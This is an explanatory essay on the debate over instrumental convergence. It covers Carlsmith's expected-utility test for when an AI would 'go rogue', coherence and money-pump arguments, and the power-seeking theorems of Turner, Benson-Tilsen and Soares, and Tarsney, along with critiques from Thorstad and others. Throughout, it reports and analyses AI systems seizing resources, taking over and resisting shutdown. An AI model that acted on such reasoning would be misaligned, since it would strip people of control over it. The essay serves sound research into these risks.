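Carlsmith also describes a way the claim could fail. Suppose the designers of an electricity grid controller want it to supply two towns, but in certain storms it supplies only one. Its objective is faulty, yet it might never consider hacking into more computers or resisting repair. Training might produce systems like this, since developers will punish any power-seeking they can see. Carlsmith hopes so but thinks it would be "a delicate dance", because the system would have to understand how power would help it and still pass over every plan that involved seeking power.

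### Useful, pursued and pursued to catastrophe

Thorstad argues that discussions of instrumental convergence conflate three claims. The weakest is that certain things, such as power, would help with many goals. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents will pursue those things. The argument for catastrophe depends on the strongest, that many agents will pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

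For example, he pursues money enough to hope that his employer pays him every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Even fewer people want to rule the world, and he thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing. Carlsmith draws a different lesson from human behavior. Few people try to start a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. He argues that people seek little power mainly because it is hard for them to get, and that they would seek more if it became easier.

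Both are right about people. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he has other values to weigh against the money. But a classic agent whose utility function counts only paperclips has no other values, so it will rob banks if that yields more paperclips. If such an agent finds power useful, whether it pursues power to the point of catastrophe depends only on whether it has the opportunity and whether doing so would yield more paperclips overall. The bank example therefore gives a reason to doubt that people will build such an agent, but doesn't show what the agent would do if they built it.

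*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a similar doubt. In most stories about convergence, one overriding goal determines everything an agent does, whereas evolved animals, including humans, have no single utility function. The paper also argues that any truly intelligent AI must be similarly flexible. That doesn't follow, because engineers don't have to organize a machine the way evolution organized animals.

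One common answer to Thorstad is that people will soon deploy misaligned systems, and that these will seek enough power to disempower humanity. Thorstad replies that "misaligned" is too broad a term. A system that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned by the usual definitions, but nobody expects it to disempower humanity as a result. To be that dangerous, a system would have to give human disempowerment far too little negative weight, or value something else so highly that achievable amounts of it outweighed the loss.

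Experiments show that trained systems can acquire the wrong goals. An agent trained to open chests with keys began to collect keys for their own sake, and in places with plenty of keys it ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks such failures are too mild, and the systems too simple, to support a prediction of catastrophe, and he expects language models to understand people too well to make errors large enough to cause one. He also disputes the theorems that some researchers have offered in place of the informal argument. His objections leave the risk unproven but do not show that it is small. They have the same effect that *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), an experimental paper on language models, attributes to other critiques of convergence, which is to "change the empirical burden" without dissolving the safety concern.

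### How much power does a goal need?

Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, attacks the weakest of the three claims, that extreme resources would help with almost any goal, by asking what the alternative is. Suppose somebody warns that Brett has a reason to cook and eat people, whatever his goals are. If this means that eating people would serve his goals better than eating poison, the warning is true, but it is alarming only if Brett has no other food.

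In the same way, extreme resources serve nearly any goal better than no resources do, but few agents will face that choice. The comparison that matters for the risk is between extreme and moderate resources, and for many goals extreme resources are no better. If Sharadin wants a stick of gum from the corner store, a dollar is as good as a million dollars.

One reply draws on Bostrom's example of a machine that keeps recounting its paperclips. A maximizer with a million dollars could pay people to check that it really had the gum. Suppose this raises its chance of success from 99.99 percent to 99.999 percent. If getting the money carries no risk, the agent takes it. But if getting the money carries a 1 percent chance of losing the gum, its overall chance of success falls to about 99 percent, and it does better to stick with the dollar. Extra resources may always help a little, as Bostrom thought,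 but not enough to justify much trouble. Sharadin suspects that any such reasons to acquire them are extremely weak.

J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to test the thesis on an agent with random desires. Even such an agent, if rational, tends to leave less to chance, preserve its desires and keep more options open. Preserving desires is on Bostrom's list, but keeping options open is not the same as seizing power. Thorstad reports Gallow's point that disempowering humans could remove options, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

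Bales and colleagues note that Gallow's skeptical results depend on drawing desires at random from all possible desires, and that real systems will not get their desires this way. Gallow defended the choice in an online discussion, saying that he was trying to read the thesis charitably, in light of orthogonality. He asked his critics which distribution they would use instead. His question is a fair challenge to both sides, because estimating how likely an agent is to favor taking over requires some view of which goals are likely, even though Bostrom's argument is meant to work without knowing what the agent wants.

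Drexler argues that if high intelligence can go with any goal, as the orthogonality thesis holds, it can go with bounded goals, which give a system little reason to seek survival or resources. He accepts the convergence thesis's claim that a wide range of goals do give reasons to seek such things, but he thinks people could get a comprehensive range of AI services from systems with bounded goals. He also rejects as circular the argument that a collection of such systems would turn itself into a single agent in order to gain power, since only something that already has an agent's goals would have a reason to do so.

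The logic is sound, but it shows only that people could avoid dangerous goals, and they may not want to. In an essay on when AI systems would seek power, Carlsmith agrees that many useful tasks are short and sees no strong commercial case for an AI that cares about the unlimited future. But he expects customers to want help with longer tasks, such as growing a company over five years or managing a retirement portfolio. Training could also give a system a longer time horizon than anyone intended. For example, a system that learned to avoid harm might also try to minimize harm in the distant future.

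### When seeking power is worth it

In the same essay, Carlsmith says he and others had left instrumental convergence too vague. An AI might have some reason to seek power but better reasons not to. He therefore asks what would make it rational for an AI to "go rogue", meaning to seek power in ways that people did not intend and that cause problems.

The argument first requires an AI that makes plans, lets those plans drive its behavior, carries them through and considers plans that involve going rogue. The AI must also care about outcomes in the world over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to hack into extra computers, even if they would be useful.

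The AI then compares its best rogue plan with its best alternative. Carlsmith describes the comparison in words, but it can also take the form of an expected utility. Let p be the probability that the rogue plan succeeds, G the value of the power it would bring, C how much the AI dislikes what it must do to get it, F the value of trying and failing, and S the value of the best alternative. Going rogue is rational if:

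p × (G − C) + (1 − p) × F > S

His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has a 50 percent chance of getting away with it. If she succeeds, she will have to flee abroad under a new identity, and she dislikes lying and stealing. Suppose she values keeping her job at 0, the money at 60, the dishonesty at −20 and failure at −100. Stealing then has an expected value of 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × (−100) = −30, so she stays honest. Her chance of success would have to be above about 71 percent for stealing to be the better choice. Her employer could prevent the theft by improving its security, paying her better or hiring someone with stronger scruples.

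The classic case removes most of these obstacles by assuming a superintelligence that can take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Failure hardly matters because p is close to 1. Scruples matter much less because an agent with so many routes to power can probably find one that its scruples don't rule out, so C is close to 0. The condition reduces to G > S, and the AI will take over if ruling the world is even slightly better for its goal than the alternative. This is why a machine in Bostrom's book might seize the planet just to recount its paperclips. If takeover is difficult, the same machine has good reason not to attempt it.

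*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses a formal model to reach a compatible conclusion. It argues that there is an important truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but that the idea is likely to predict behavior better when agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence could easily take over if AI abilities rose very fast. He doesn't think it is obvious, because that system would arrive in a world that slightly weaker AIs had already changed. Some of them would be improving computer security or watching the new system, and rival projects would have powerful systems too. But those AIs might join an attempt to take power or make separate attempts. He thinks the default path leads to a point where people stay in control only if they can keep restricting what their AIs can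 do, or if the AIs choose not to take power.

### Which steps need evidence

Argument alone can establish orthogonality as a claim about what is possible. It can also show that power helps with long-term, open-ended goals, which is close to true by definition. Some of the other premises need little further argument. Companies are trying to build AI agents that can plan and carry out long tasks, and Carlsmith thinks existing agents already meet many of his conditions for being the right kind of agent. Premise 6, that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, is mainly a moral question. Thorstad notes that a critic could reject it by holding, for example, that future people's lives would not make the world better.

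The steps in between depend on facts about particular systems. Researchers need to know how strongly training leads a system to weigh human interests, how far ahead its goals extend and how often it considers plans that involve taking power. They can study this in systems that are too weak to take over. They also need to know how hard takeover would be, which depends on the defenses people build as well as on the AI. The classic case, which assumes the easiest takeover, is the hardest to test because an experiment on a system that could take over the world would be safe only if the system were already trustworthy.

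## Whether a capable agent must maximize a utility function

Carlsmith's test for when an AI would go rogue and the paperclip maker's choice about the river both depend on comparing expected utilities, but a real machine might not choose this way. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney models agents as maximizing expected utility, but calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption". The usual case for the assumption combines a theorem about consistent preferences with the argument that inconsistent agents waste resources and that training or self-improvement will remove this waste.

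### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The theorem is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, and a guaranteed outcome counts as one too. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, lists the theorem's four conditions, or axioms. In plain words, they are:

1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
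2. Transitivity: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
3. Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a 10 percent chance of X to a 10 percent chance of Y, if the other 90 percent brings the same thing in both cases. The same holds for any other probability above zero.
4. Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will give up Y for a gamble between X and Z when the chance of X is high enough, and keep Y when that chance is low enough.

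Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent meets all four conditions if and only if, for some utility function, it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

An agent's utilities can be worked out from its preferences. For example, an agent might prefer a car to a bicycle and a bicycle to nothing. If the car has a utility of 1 and getting nothing has a utility of 0, the bicycle's utility is the chance of winning the car that the agent considers exactly as good as a guaranteed bicycle. If that chance is 30 percent, the bicycle's utility is 0.3, and the agent must value a 50 percent chance of the bicycle the same as a 15 percent chance of the car. The scale is arbitrary, since doubling every utility or adding a million to each would not change any of the agent's choices.

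The theorem gives no reason to think that a machine will meet the conditions. For that, the case relies on the argument about waste.

### Paying to go in circles

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 for any swap it likes. It starts with A and $100. It pays $1 to swap A for C, $1 to swap C for B, and $1 to swap B for A, which leaves it with A and $97. Anyone who repeats the offers can take another $3 each round, which is why philosophers call this a money pump. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to assign A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

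Yudkowsky describes a money pump for violations of the independence axiom in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 9 percent chance of $5 million to a 10 percent chance of $1 million. But the second pair of gambles is equivalent to a 10 percent chance of facing the first pair, so someone with both preferences violates independence. Such a person would pay a cent to switch from the 10 percent gamble to the 9 percent one. Suppose two dice rolls settle the gamble. If a prize is still possible after the first roll, the person faces the first pair of gambles and pays another cent to switch back, which returns them to their original choice two cents poorer.

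*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) extends the argument to tradeoffs. In its example, a hospital administrator wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If he pays for the transplant when he could have bought ten more machines, he saves one life instead of 30. To avoid such losses, he has to spend as if a life had the same price in every decision, even if he never thinks of a price. The argument doesn't show that he must want to save lives.

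Omohundro (2008) concluded in *The Basic AI Drives* that self-improving systems would come to represent their goals as utility functions. He explained why in a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009). In markets, rivals look for a person's inconsistencies and make money from them, and in evolution, competing species exploit each other's weaknesses in a similar way. Both pressures act only on weaknesses that a competitor is already exploiting, but a machine that can redesign itself could look for every possible weakness and fix the ones that are easy to fix.

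Yudkowsky's version doesn't require the machine to redesign itself or to know any decision theory. Programmers might notice that their system is wasting money, or training might reward policies that waste less. He also drew a weaker conclusion than the one people often attribute to him. Perfect consistency takes too much computation, so he claimed only that people won't be able to predict any large, wasteful inconsistency in a highly optimized machine, because any inconsistency simple enough for them to spot would be simple enough for the machine to remove. He allowed for exceptions, such as inconsistencies that waste nothing, and warned developers not to let a safety plan depend on the machine being consistent.

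### A utility function for every twitch

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that any behavior is compatible with maximizing expected utility. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) explains his argument with a creature that twitches on the ground. A utility function can assign 1 to whatever the creature does in each situation and 0 to anything else, where a situation includes the entire history of the world so far. The creature maximizes this function perfectly by twitching, and it has no use for money or power.

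The same trick lets us describe the agent in the money pump as maximizing utility, since it may value the history in which it pays 3 and gets A back. Grace compares it to someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveler ends up where they started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited them, because they wanted to spend time in Paris. So we can't predict anything from the claim that a machine will maximize expected utility until we specify what its utility function depends on. The paperclip story assumes that it depends on how many paperclips exist, and most of the story's prediction comes from that assumption.

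Drexler makes a related argument, and his 2019 report concludes that models of agents cover only a small part of the range of possible intelligent systems. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) also broadly agrees with Shah but treats the issue as more complex than he did.

Grace thinks the objection is weaker than it seems, because an argument can make some behavior more likely without ruling anything out. She also points out that a system may be in conflict internally even if its behavior could be consistent. In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then saves $1 by accepting evening-only access. It is now paying $6 for a membership that excludes the classes it paid extra for. Some utility function fits this sequence. But if the program weighs the user's money against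 the quality of the membership, and weighs them differently each time, the program, its makers and its users all have a reason to fix the inconsistency.

Grace expects such repairs to leave a system with much the same goals and less waste. A system that treats one red ball as worth anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a figure like twelve, and is very unlikely to end up with one exact sequence of twitches as its goal. This is plausible, but it applies only to systems that already have something like preferences about outcomes. Grace also says nobody knows how strong the pressure to make such repairs is. Humans have faced it for hundreds of thousands of years and still choose inconsistently between the $1 million and $5 million gambles.

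### Options an agent cannot rank

Thornley objects that an agent can lack a utility function and still never lose money for nothing. His argument targets completeness. Suppose someone cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose it. If they still cannot choose, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

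This person also seems vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose they own the egg and swap it for the album, which they don't consider worse. If they then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, which they don't consider worse than the album, they have lost a dollar. But they don't have to make the second swap. They can protect themselves by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Having turned down the egg, they refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album.

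The rule doesn't require them to act against their preferences, because they never preferred the reduced egg to the album. An agent with circular preferences could follow the rule only by refusing the last swap, which would mean giving up something it prefers. Thornley proves that an agent with gaps can always follow the rule without acting against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. An agent without that foresight might still lose money, but he attributes this to its ignorance, not its preferences.

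He concludes that no theorem shows that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid such losses. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about losses. The complete class theorem, which people also often cite, is about losses but assumes completeness and transitivity. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money pumps for all four axioms in 2022, but the ones for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. Tarsney is also skeptical of the argument from losses, and cites Thornley and Adam Bales.

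Shah replied that Thornley was using an odd definition of "coherence theorem". He offered a simple theorem of his own, that an agent has no circular preferences if it puts a price on every swap and cannot be money-pumped. They then agreed on nearly all the facts, including that completeness is an extra assumption. Shah added that coherence theorems alone cannot establish AI risk, because someone must also argue that the AI will have goals, though he thinks there are plausible arguments for that.

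Incomplete preferences do not make an agent safe by themselves. A machine that cannot compare paperclips with staples but always prefers more of either has no utility function over the two, yet it would still poison a river to make one more paperclip if the number of staples stayed the same. Gaps in an agent's preferences help only if they fall between the right options, and some researchers have proposed building such gaps into agents so that they don't resist shutdown.

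### Would strict maximization make a machine less capable?

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* goes further and argues that forcing a language model to maximize one utility function would make it less intelligent. A chess player with about 30 moves on each of 60 turns faces roughly 4 × 10^88 possible sequences. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^2000 possible versions. No computer can evaluate them all, so an intelligent system must ignore nearly all of them. According to the paper, people do this with many partly conflicting values that direct their attention to what matters, and language models have absorbed similar values from human writing. A model forced to consider only paperclips would lose this guidance.

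The paper's example is a machine that tries to remove every obstacle to making paperclips. It would have to plan for termites, rust, floods, software bugs and much else, and the plans would interfere with one another. For instance, replacing wood with metal would stop the termites but add to the rust.

This is a good argument against exact maximization, which Yudkowsky also considered out of reach, but it is much weaker against a machine that pursues one goal approximately. Chess programs beat the best humans after examining a tiny fraction of the possible games, because they can estimate which positions are promising. All of that guidance about what is relevant serves the single goal of winning. A paperclip maker could similarly learn which obstacles matter without valuing anything except paperclips. The paper may still be right that a company would damage a language model by stripping out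 the values it learned from people, but an experiment would have to show that.

### What long tasks select for

One argument that machines will be goal-directed does not depend on the axioms. Developers often train systems by grading results, such as whether a program passes its tests. A system that goes in circles scores badly, even if some utility function ranks going in circles first. Training therefore selects against agents like Shah's twitching creature, although the theorem allows them.

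Longer tasks increase this pressure. Suppose each step of a task has a 1 percent chance of going wrong. A system that cannot recover from mistakes will finish a 100-step task 37 percent of the time, but a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts. If it can repair nine out of ten mistakes, it will finish the longer task 37 percent of the time. To repair a mistake nobody foresaw, it has to choose its next action based on where that action is likely to lead. Systems that succeed at long, hard tasks will therefore tend to steer toward outcomes, whether or not anyone meant to build an agent.

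The argument does not establish which outcomes those are. A system might steer toward a working program and then stop. Training on separate tasks does little to shape how a system would trade one task off against another, or what it would do with unlimited time. Inconsistencies in these choices may not hurt its performance during training, so they could persist under the exception Yudkowsky allowed.

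*Drexler on AI Risk* quotes Drexler's point that a group of rational agents need not maximize any utility function. Suppose two agents each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while an agent that betrays a cooperating partner earns 5 and leaves the partner with 0. Each agent earns more by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray and earn 1. Together they earn 2 instead of 6, even though neither has made a mistake by its own standards. One reader asked whether this would still happen if the agents used a different decision theory, since two agents that knew they reasoned alike might cooperate.

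A conditional version of the original argument still holds. If a machine cares about outcomes over a long period, it will probably waste little of what it values, and people shouldn't count on exploiting its inconsistencies to control it. Such a machine could be dangerous for the reasons Bostrom gave even if it has no exact utility function. Whether training produces preferences that are stable across tasks is an empirical question, and researchers have begun to measure how consistent language models' choices are.

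## Theorems on power-seeking

Between 2016 and 2025, several researchers formalized versions of instrumental convergence. Most of their theorems assume that the agent maximizes utility or reward, and concern which actions are best for most of the goals it could have.

Suppose an agent has two actions. One shuts it down and leads to one outcome. The other keeps it running and lets it choose among three other outcomes. We don't know the agent's goals, so we model the utilities of the four outcomes as independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each outcome is equally likely to be the best. Three of the four outcomes require staying on, so the agent prefers to keep running with probability 3/4. If staying on lets it choose among n outcomes, the probability is n/(n + 1), which is 99.9 percent when n is 999.

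The agent does not value survival for its own sake. The result does not depend on the shape of the distribution, but it does depend on how the modeler counts outcomes. If the modeler splits shutdown into three outcomes, one for each room the machine could stop in, the probability of avoiding shutdown falls to 1/2.

### Taking resources from a region the agent ignores

The earliest of these theorems, from *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), involve no random goals. The paper models a universe made up of separate regions. At each step, an agent picks an action for every region and divides its resources among the regions. Some actions need resources, and some eventually yield more than they use, as building a solar panel does. The agent scores the final state of each region and picks the strategy with the highest total.

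Suppose that people live in a region whose state does not directly affect the agent's score. The agent can take resources from the region without lasting loss and use them to reach a higher total score elsewhere than it otherwise could. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that every optimal strategy takes some of these resources. This remains true if the agent cares about the region a little. For example, suppose the best total elsewhere is 100 without the region's resources and 130 with them. If the region's state can change the agent's score by at most 20, every optimal strategy still takes resources, because the gain of 30 is larger. If it can change the score by 40, the theorem no longer guarantees this.

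In the paper's toy example, the agent takes nearly all the resources, where taking only some might have done little harm. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or burned out. Burning a bit yields one unit of energy, and flipping a bit uses one. The agent wants as many 1s as possible and gives each region a weight. If the people's region has zero weight and the other regions contain enough 0s to flip, the agent burns all of that region's bits or all but one. If the region has a positive weight, the agent turns its bits into 1s or burns them, leaving at most a single 0, so in both cases people who wanted some other pattern don't get it.

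Benson-Tilsen and Soares used the model to answer critics who expected powerful machines to trade with people or leave them alone. In the model, the agent trades only as long as trade yields more than force. Plentiful resources elsewhere in space don't protect the Earth, because the agent can collect those and the Earth's as well. Its decision depends on whether taking the Earth's resources would use up more than it gains. This is a good answer to those critics, but the amount used up depends on how well people can resist, and the model treats resistance as one more predictable feature of a region. The model also assumes that the agent is nearly omniscient and that regions have sharp borders, which they don't have in real environments.

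This theorem is the closest to the classic problem because it assumes a goal that leaves people out. It doesn't address how likely an agent is to have such a goal.

### What "most" reward functions means

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what an agent would do under most goals. They modeled the world as a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It has a finite number of states, and the agent moves between them by acting and earns a reward in each. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. An optimal policy earns the highest possible total reward, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step it lies in the future.

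They defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state s is how well the agent could do from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the total reward that an optimal policy earns starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s, because the agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction in front converts the total into a reward per step. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. One action seeks more power than another if it leads to states with more power.

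The theorem assumes a symmetry between the agent's options. Suppose the agent must choose between two doors that lock behind it, one to a small room and one to a large room. The symmetry holds if swapping the labels of some states would turn everything the agent can do in the small room into something it can do in the large one, so that the large room contains a copy of the small one and perhaps more. Turner and colleagues proved that, under this condition, the large room gives the agent at least as much power for most reward functions, and that choosing it tends to be optimal.

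"Most" has a technical meaning here, which a later paper, Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), illustrates with the video game Pac-Man. It considers three endings: a ghost kills Pac-Man, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways. Two of them make death the best ending, and four favor staying alive. Turner and colleagues' theorem compares options by the same kind of count. Among all the ways of reassigning any reward function's rewards to different states, at least as many favor the larger option as favor the smaller one. The theorem counts every reassignment equally, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be likelier than others in practice.

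Turner and colleagues also proved a result about shutdown for agents that care only about their long-run average reward. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave. If there are other states where the agent could stay forever, most reward functions favor ending up in one of those. The researchers concluded that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them "if physically possible".

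Optimal policies do not necessarily seek power. In one of the paper's examples, one road leads to a junction with three destinations, and another leads directly to a junction with two of the same three. With uniformly distributed rewards, the first junction has a power of 3/4 and the second has 2/3. But the second road is better in two-thirds of cases, because the first is longer and worth taking only when the destination it alone reaches is the best.

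The proofs cover exactly optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. Turner and colleagues also conjectured that optimal agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but wrote that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies disempower other agents.

### Decision procedures that people can aim

Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption that the agent is optimal. They considered any decision procedure with adjustable settings, such as a training method that takes a reward function and produces an agent. Such a procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if every combination of settings that makes it favor A can be rearranged to make it favor B. If each combination that favors A has n such rearrangements, and all the rearranged combinations are different from one another, then combinations that favor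 B outnumber those that favor A by at least n to 1. In the shutdown example, the utility of shutdown can be swapped with that of any of the three open outcomes, so n = 3 and the probability of favoring the open outcomes is at least 3/4.

Many procedures meet this condition, including one that picks an ending for Pac-Man at random. Knowing that an agent "tends to seek power" in this sense may therefore tell us very little about what it is trying to do. A procedure that makes the same choice whatever its settings doesn't meet the condition if that choice is in A.

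Turner and Tadepalli's main example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. A training method called DQN is not retargetable in this game, because it explores so poorly that its agents never leave the first room, whatever values the trainers give the items. A method that can explore a few more rooms is more retargetable. Its agent stays in the first room if a key there is worth more than a sword in another room, but leaves to get the sword if the trainers swap the two values. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable and will eventually produce agents that tend to seek power over people.

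In the same game, the result depends heavily on what the settings describe. Suppose the player has five possible moves and dies unless its first is down. Most settings that attach rewards to moves favor one of the other four, so the player dies, while most settings that attach rewards to what happens later favor going down and surviving. Turner and Tadepalli consider the first kind of procedure less worrying, and less useful, than the second. Applying their theorem to a real training method requires knowing which kind it is.

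Trainers also don't choose settings at random. If they can aim a procedure at many outcomes, they can aim it at good ones. The theorem gives reason for concern when they don't know which settings are good, or when training doesn't give the agent the goal they intended.

### When options have no ranking by power

Both of Turner's papers, like the regional model, describe the environment in some detail, but Tarsney wanted a more general result. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events with at least three possible outcomes. Its utility function is drawn at random from any distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function, and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent to everything.

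In this framework, an agent's power is the set of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about. If option X offers every lottery that option Y does and some others, a random agent is more likely to choose X. If X also extends Y's set in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent is almost certain to choose X, and will accept a small enough risk to get it. Tarsney argues that this supports some of the familiar claims about instrumental goals. A machine that survives can still choose to do nothing, so survival gives it at least the options that destruction would. Similarly, an agent that gets free information can ignore it.

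Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney concedes that his first results are elementary, but replies that they also show when an agent would give up something else to gain power. He thinks a bigger problem is that the results seldom apply to real choices, because most options open some possibilities and close others. He therefore also compares sets of lotteries after relabeling the outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues did, and gets weaker results.

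He then proved that no ranking by power can cover every choice and still predict what random agents will prefer. Take four outcomes. Option X lets the agent block one outcome, and the other three then have a probability of 1/3 each. Option Y lets it boost one outcome to a probability of 1/2, and the others have 1/6 each. Consider two agents, one that is happy with any outcome but one and another that is happy with only one. Their best expected utilities are:

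| Agent | X: block one outcome | Y: boost one outcome | Absolute power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 | 1 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

The easily pleased agent chooses X and the other chooses Y. A distribution over goals can treat all four outcomes alike and still produce almost entirely either type of agent. Someone who knows only this about the agents' goals can't predict which option they will tend to choose, and calling either option more powerful doesn't help.

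The last column shows why prediction improves as agents get close to absolute power. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, so no option is better for any agent. Expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. But agents differ in what they would risk for it. The easily pleased agent already gets 1 from option X, so it would take no risk. If the other agent's only alternative is Y, it would accept almost a 50 percent chance of ending up with nothing. Tarsney expects his results to be of little use for predicting what agents will do in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope for absolute power and seeking it is risky.

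One agent can have more power without another having less. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that the group will accept anyone's suggestion, so each of them has absolute power over the toppings. When agents want different things and won't defer, more power for one usually means less for another, but Tarsney leaves the formal conditions for this to future work.

### Counting sheep

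The first of Thorstad's three objections to Turner and colleagues' theorem is that it supports the wrong premise. Thorstad argues that a result about shutdown mainly shows how an agent already trying to disempower humanity would respond to people trying to stop it, not that agents would try to disempower humanity in the first place. Power in the theorem's sense is just the ability to achieve goals, so an agent that wants to save the whales would seek it too. Thorstad fairly describes what the theorem leaves out, and Turner and colleagues address this only with their conjecture about resources.

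The second objection uses the theorem to reach the opposite conclusion. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything else the agent could do, and the theorem then implies that most reward functions favor going there. In the shutdown example, a Dreamland of nine states would contain the best of the twelve outcomes with probability 3/4, so the agent would usually go there.

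If agents really would do this, people could make them safe by building a Dreamland. More plausibly, a sensible agent wouldn't, because it would see that all those states are much the same. The number of states is then a poor guide to behavior. A paperclip maximizer makes no paperclips in Dreamland, however many states Dreamland has. It also makes none after shutdown, so it still has a reason to keep running, but that reason comes from what it values, not from the number of states.

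Thorstad's third objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates more rearrangements that favor crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, most rearrangements of an AI's values might favor avoiding shutdown, but training doesn't pick among them at random.

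He goes further, suggesting that a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. It might well reach that conclusion, but if the orthogonality thesis is true, it might not care. His objection to counting doesn't depend on that suggestion.

Training could greatly change the result in the shutdown example. Suppose it makes shutdown attractive, so that shutdown's utility falls between 0.9 and 1, while the utilities of the three open outcomes still range from 0 to 1. If all the draws are uniform and independent, the probability that the agent prefers to keep running falls from 75 percent to 14 percent. With 1,000 open outcomes, it rises to 99 percent, because at least one of them will almost certainly have a higher utility than shutdown. But an agent that judges outcomes by what they have in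 common won't value them independently. If all 1,000 involve harming people and the agent values them equally, they count as a single draw, and the probability is 5 percent.

### From random goals to trained ones

Turner came to doubt that his theorems apply to trained systems. In May 2023, he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his blog post on the early results. He called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gave an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. In training, reward determines how the algorithm adjusts a network's parameters. The trained network may behave in ways that earned reward without having reward as its goal, so a proof about the best policy for a reward function may not describe a network trained with that function. Turner thought his 2022 paper with Tadepalli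 treated reward more realistically.

*Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) extended the criticism to other arguments based on counting possible AI systems. In one example, a neural network learned to add four-digit numbers after training on 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost every mathematical function that gets those 992 right gets most of the others wrong, so a simple count would have wrongly predicted that the network would fail on new problems. Training favors some functions heavily over others, and it may also favor some goals over others, whether good or bad.

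Turner still worried about people deliberately building agents and giving them large-scale tasks. He doubted only that language models would become an existential risk without people doing this. Companies now sell agents for long tasks, so his worry applies to a growing share of the systems in use.

Counting could still help predict what an agent does in situations that training never covered. If the agent has learned nothing that bears on shutdown or on three new outcomes, and its values for all four are effectively random, the probability that it avoids shutdown is again 3/4. But networks usually carry over what they have learned to new cases, as the one that learned addition did. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists three settings in which researchers have proved or measured power-seeking: optimal policies with symmetric reward distributions, learned goals under certain assumptions about training,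 and reinforcement learning in small grid worlds. The paper calls it "an open empirical question" whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a loss.

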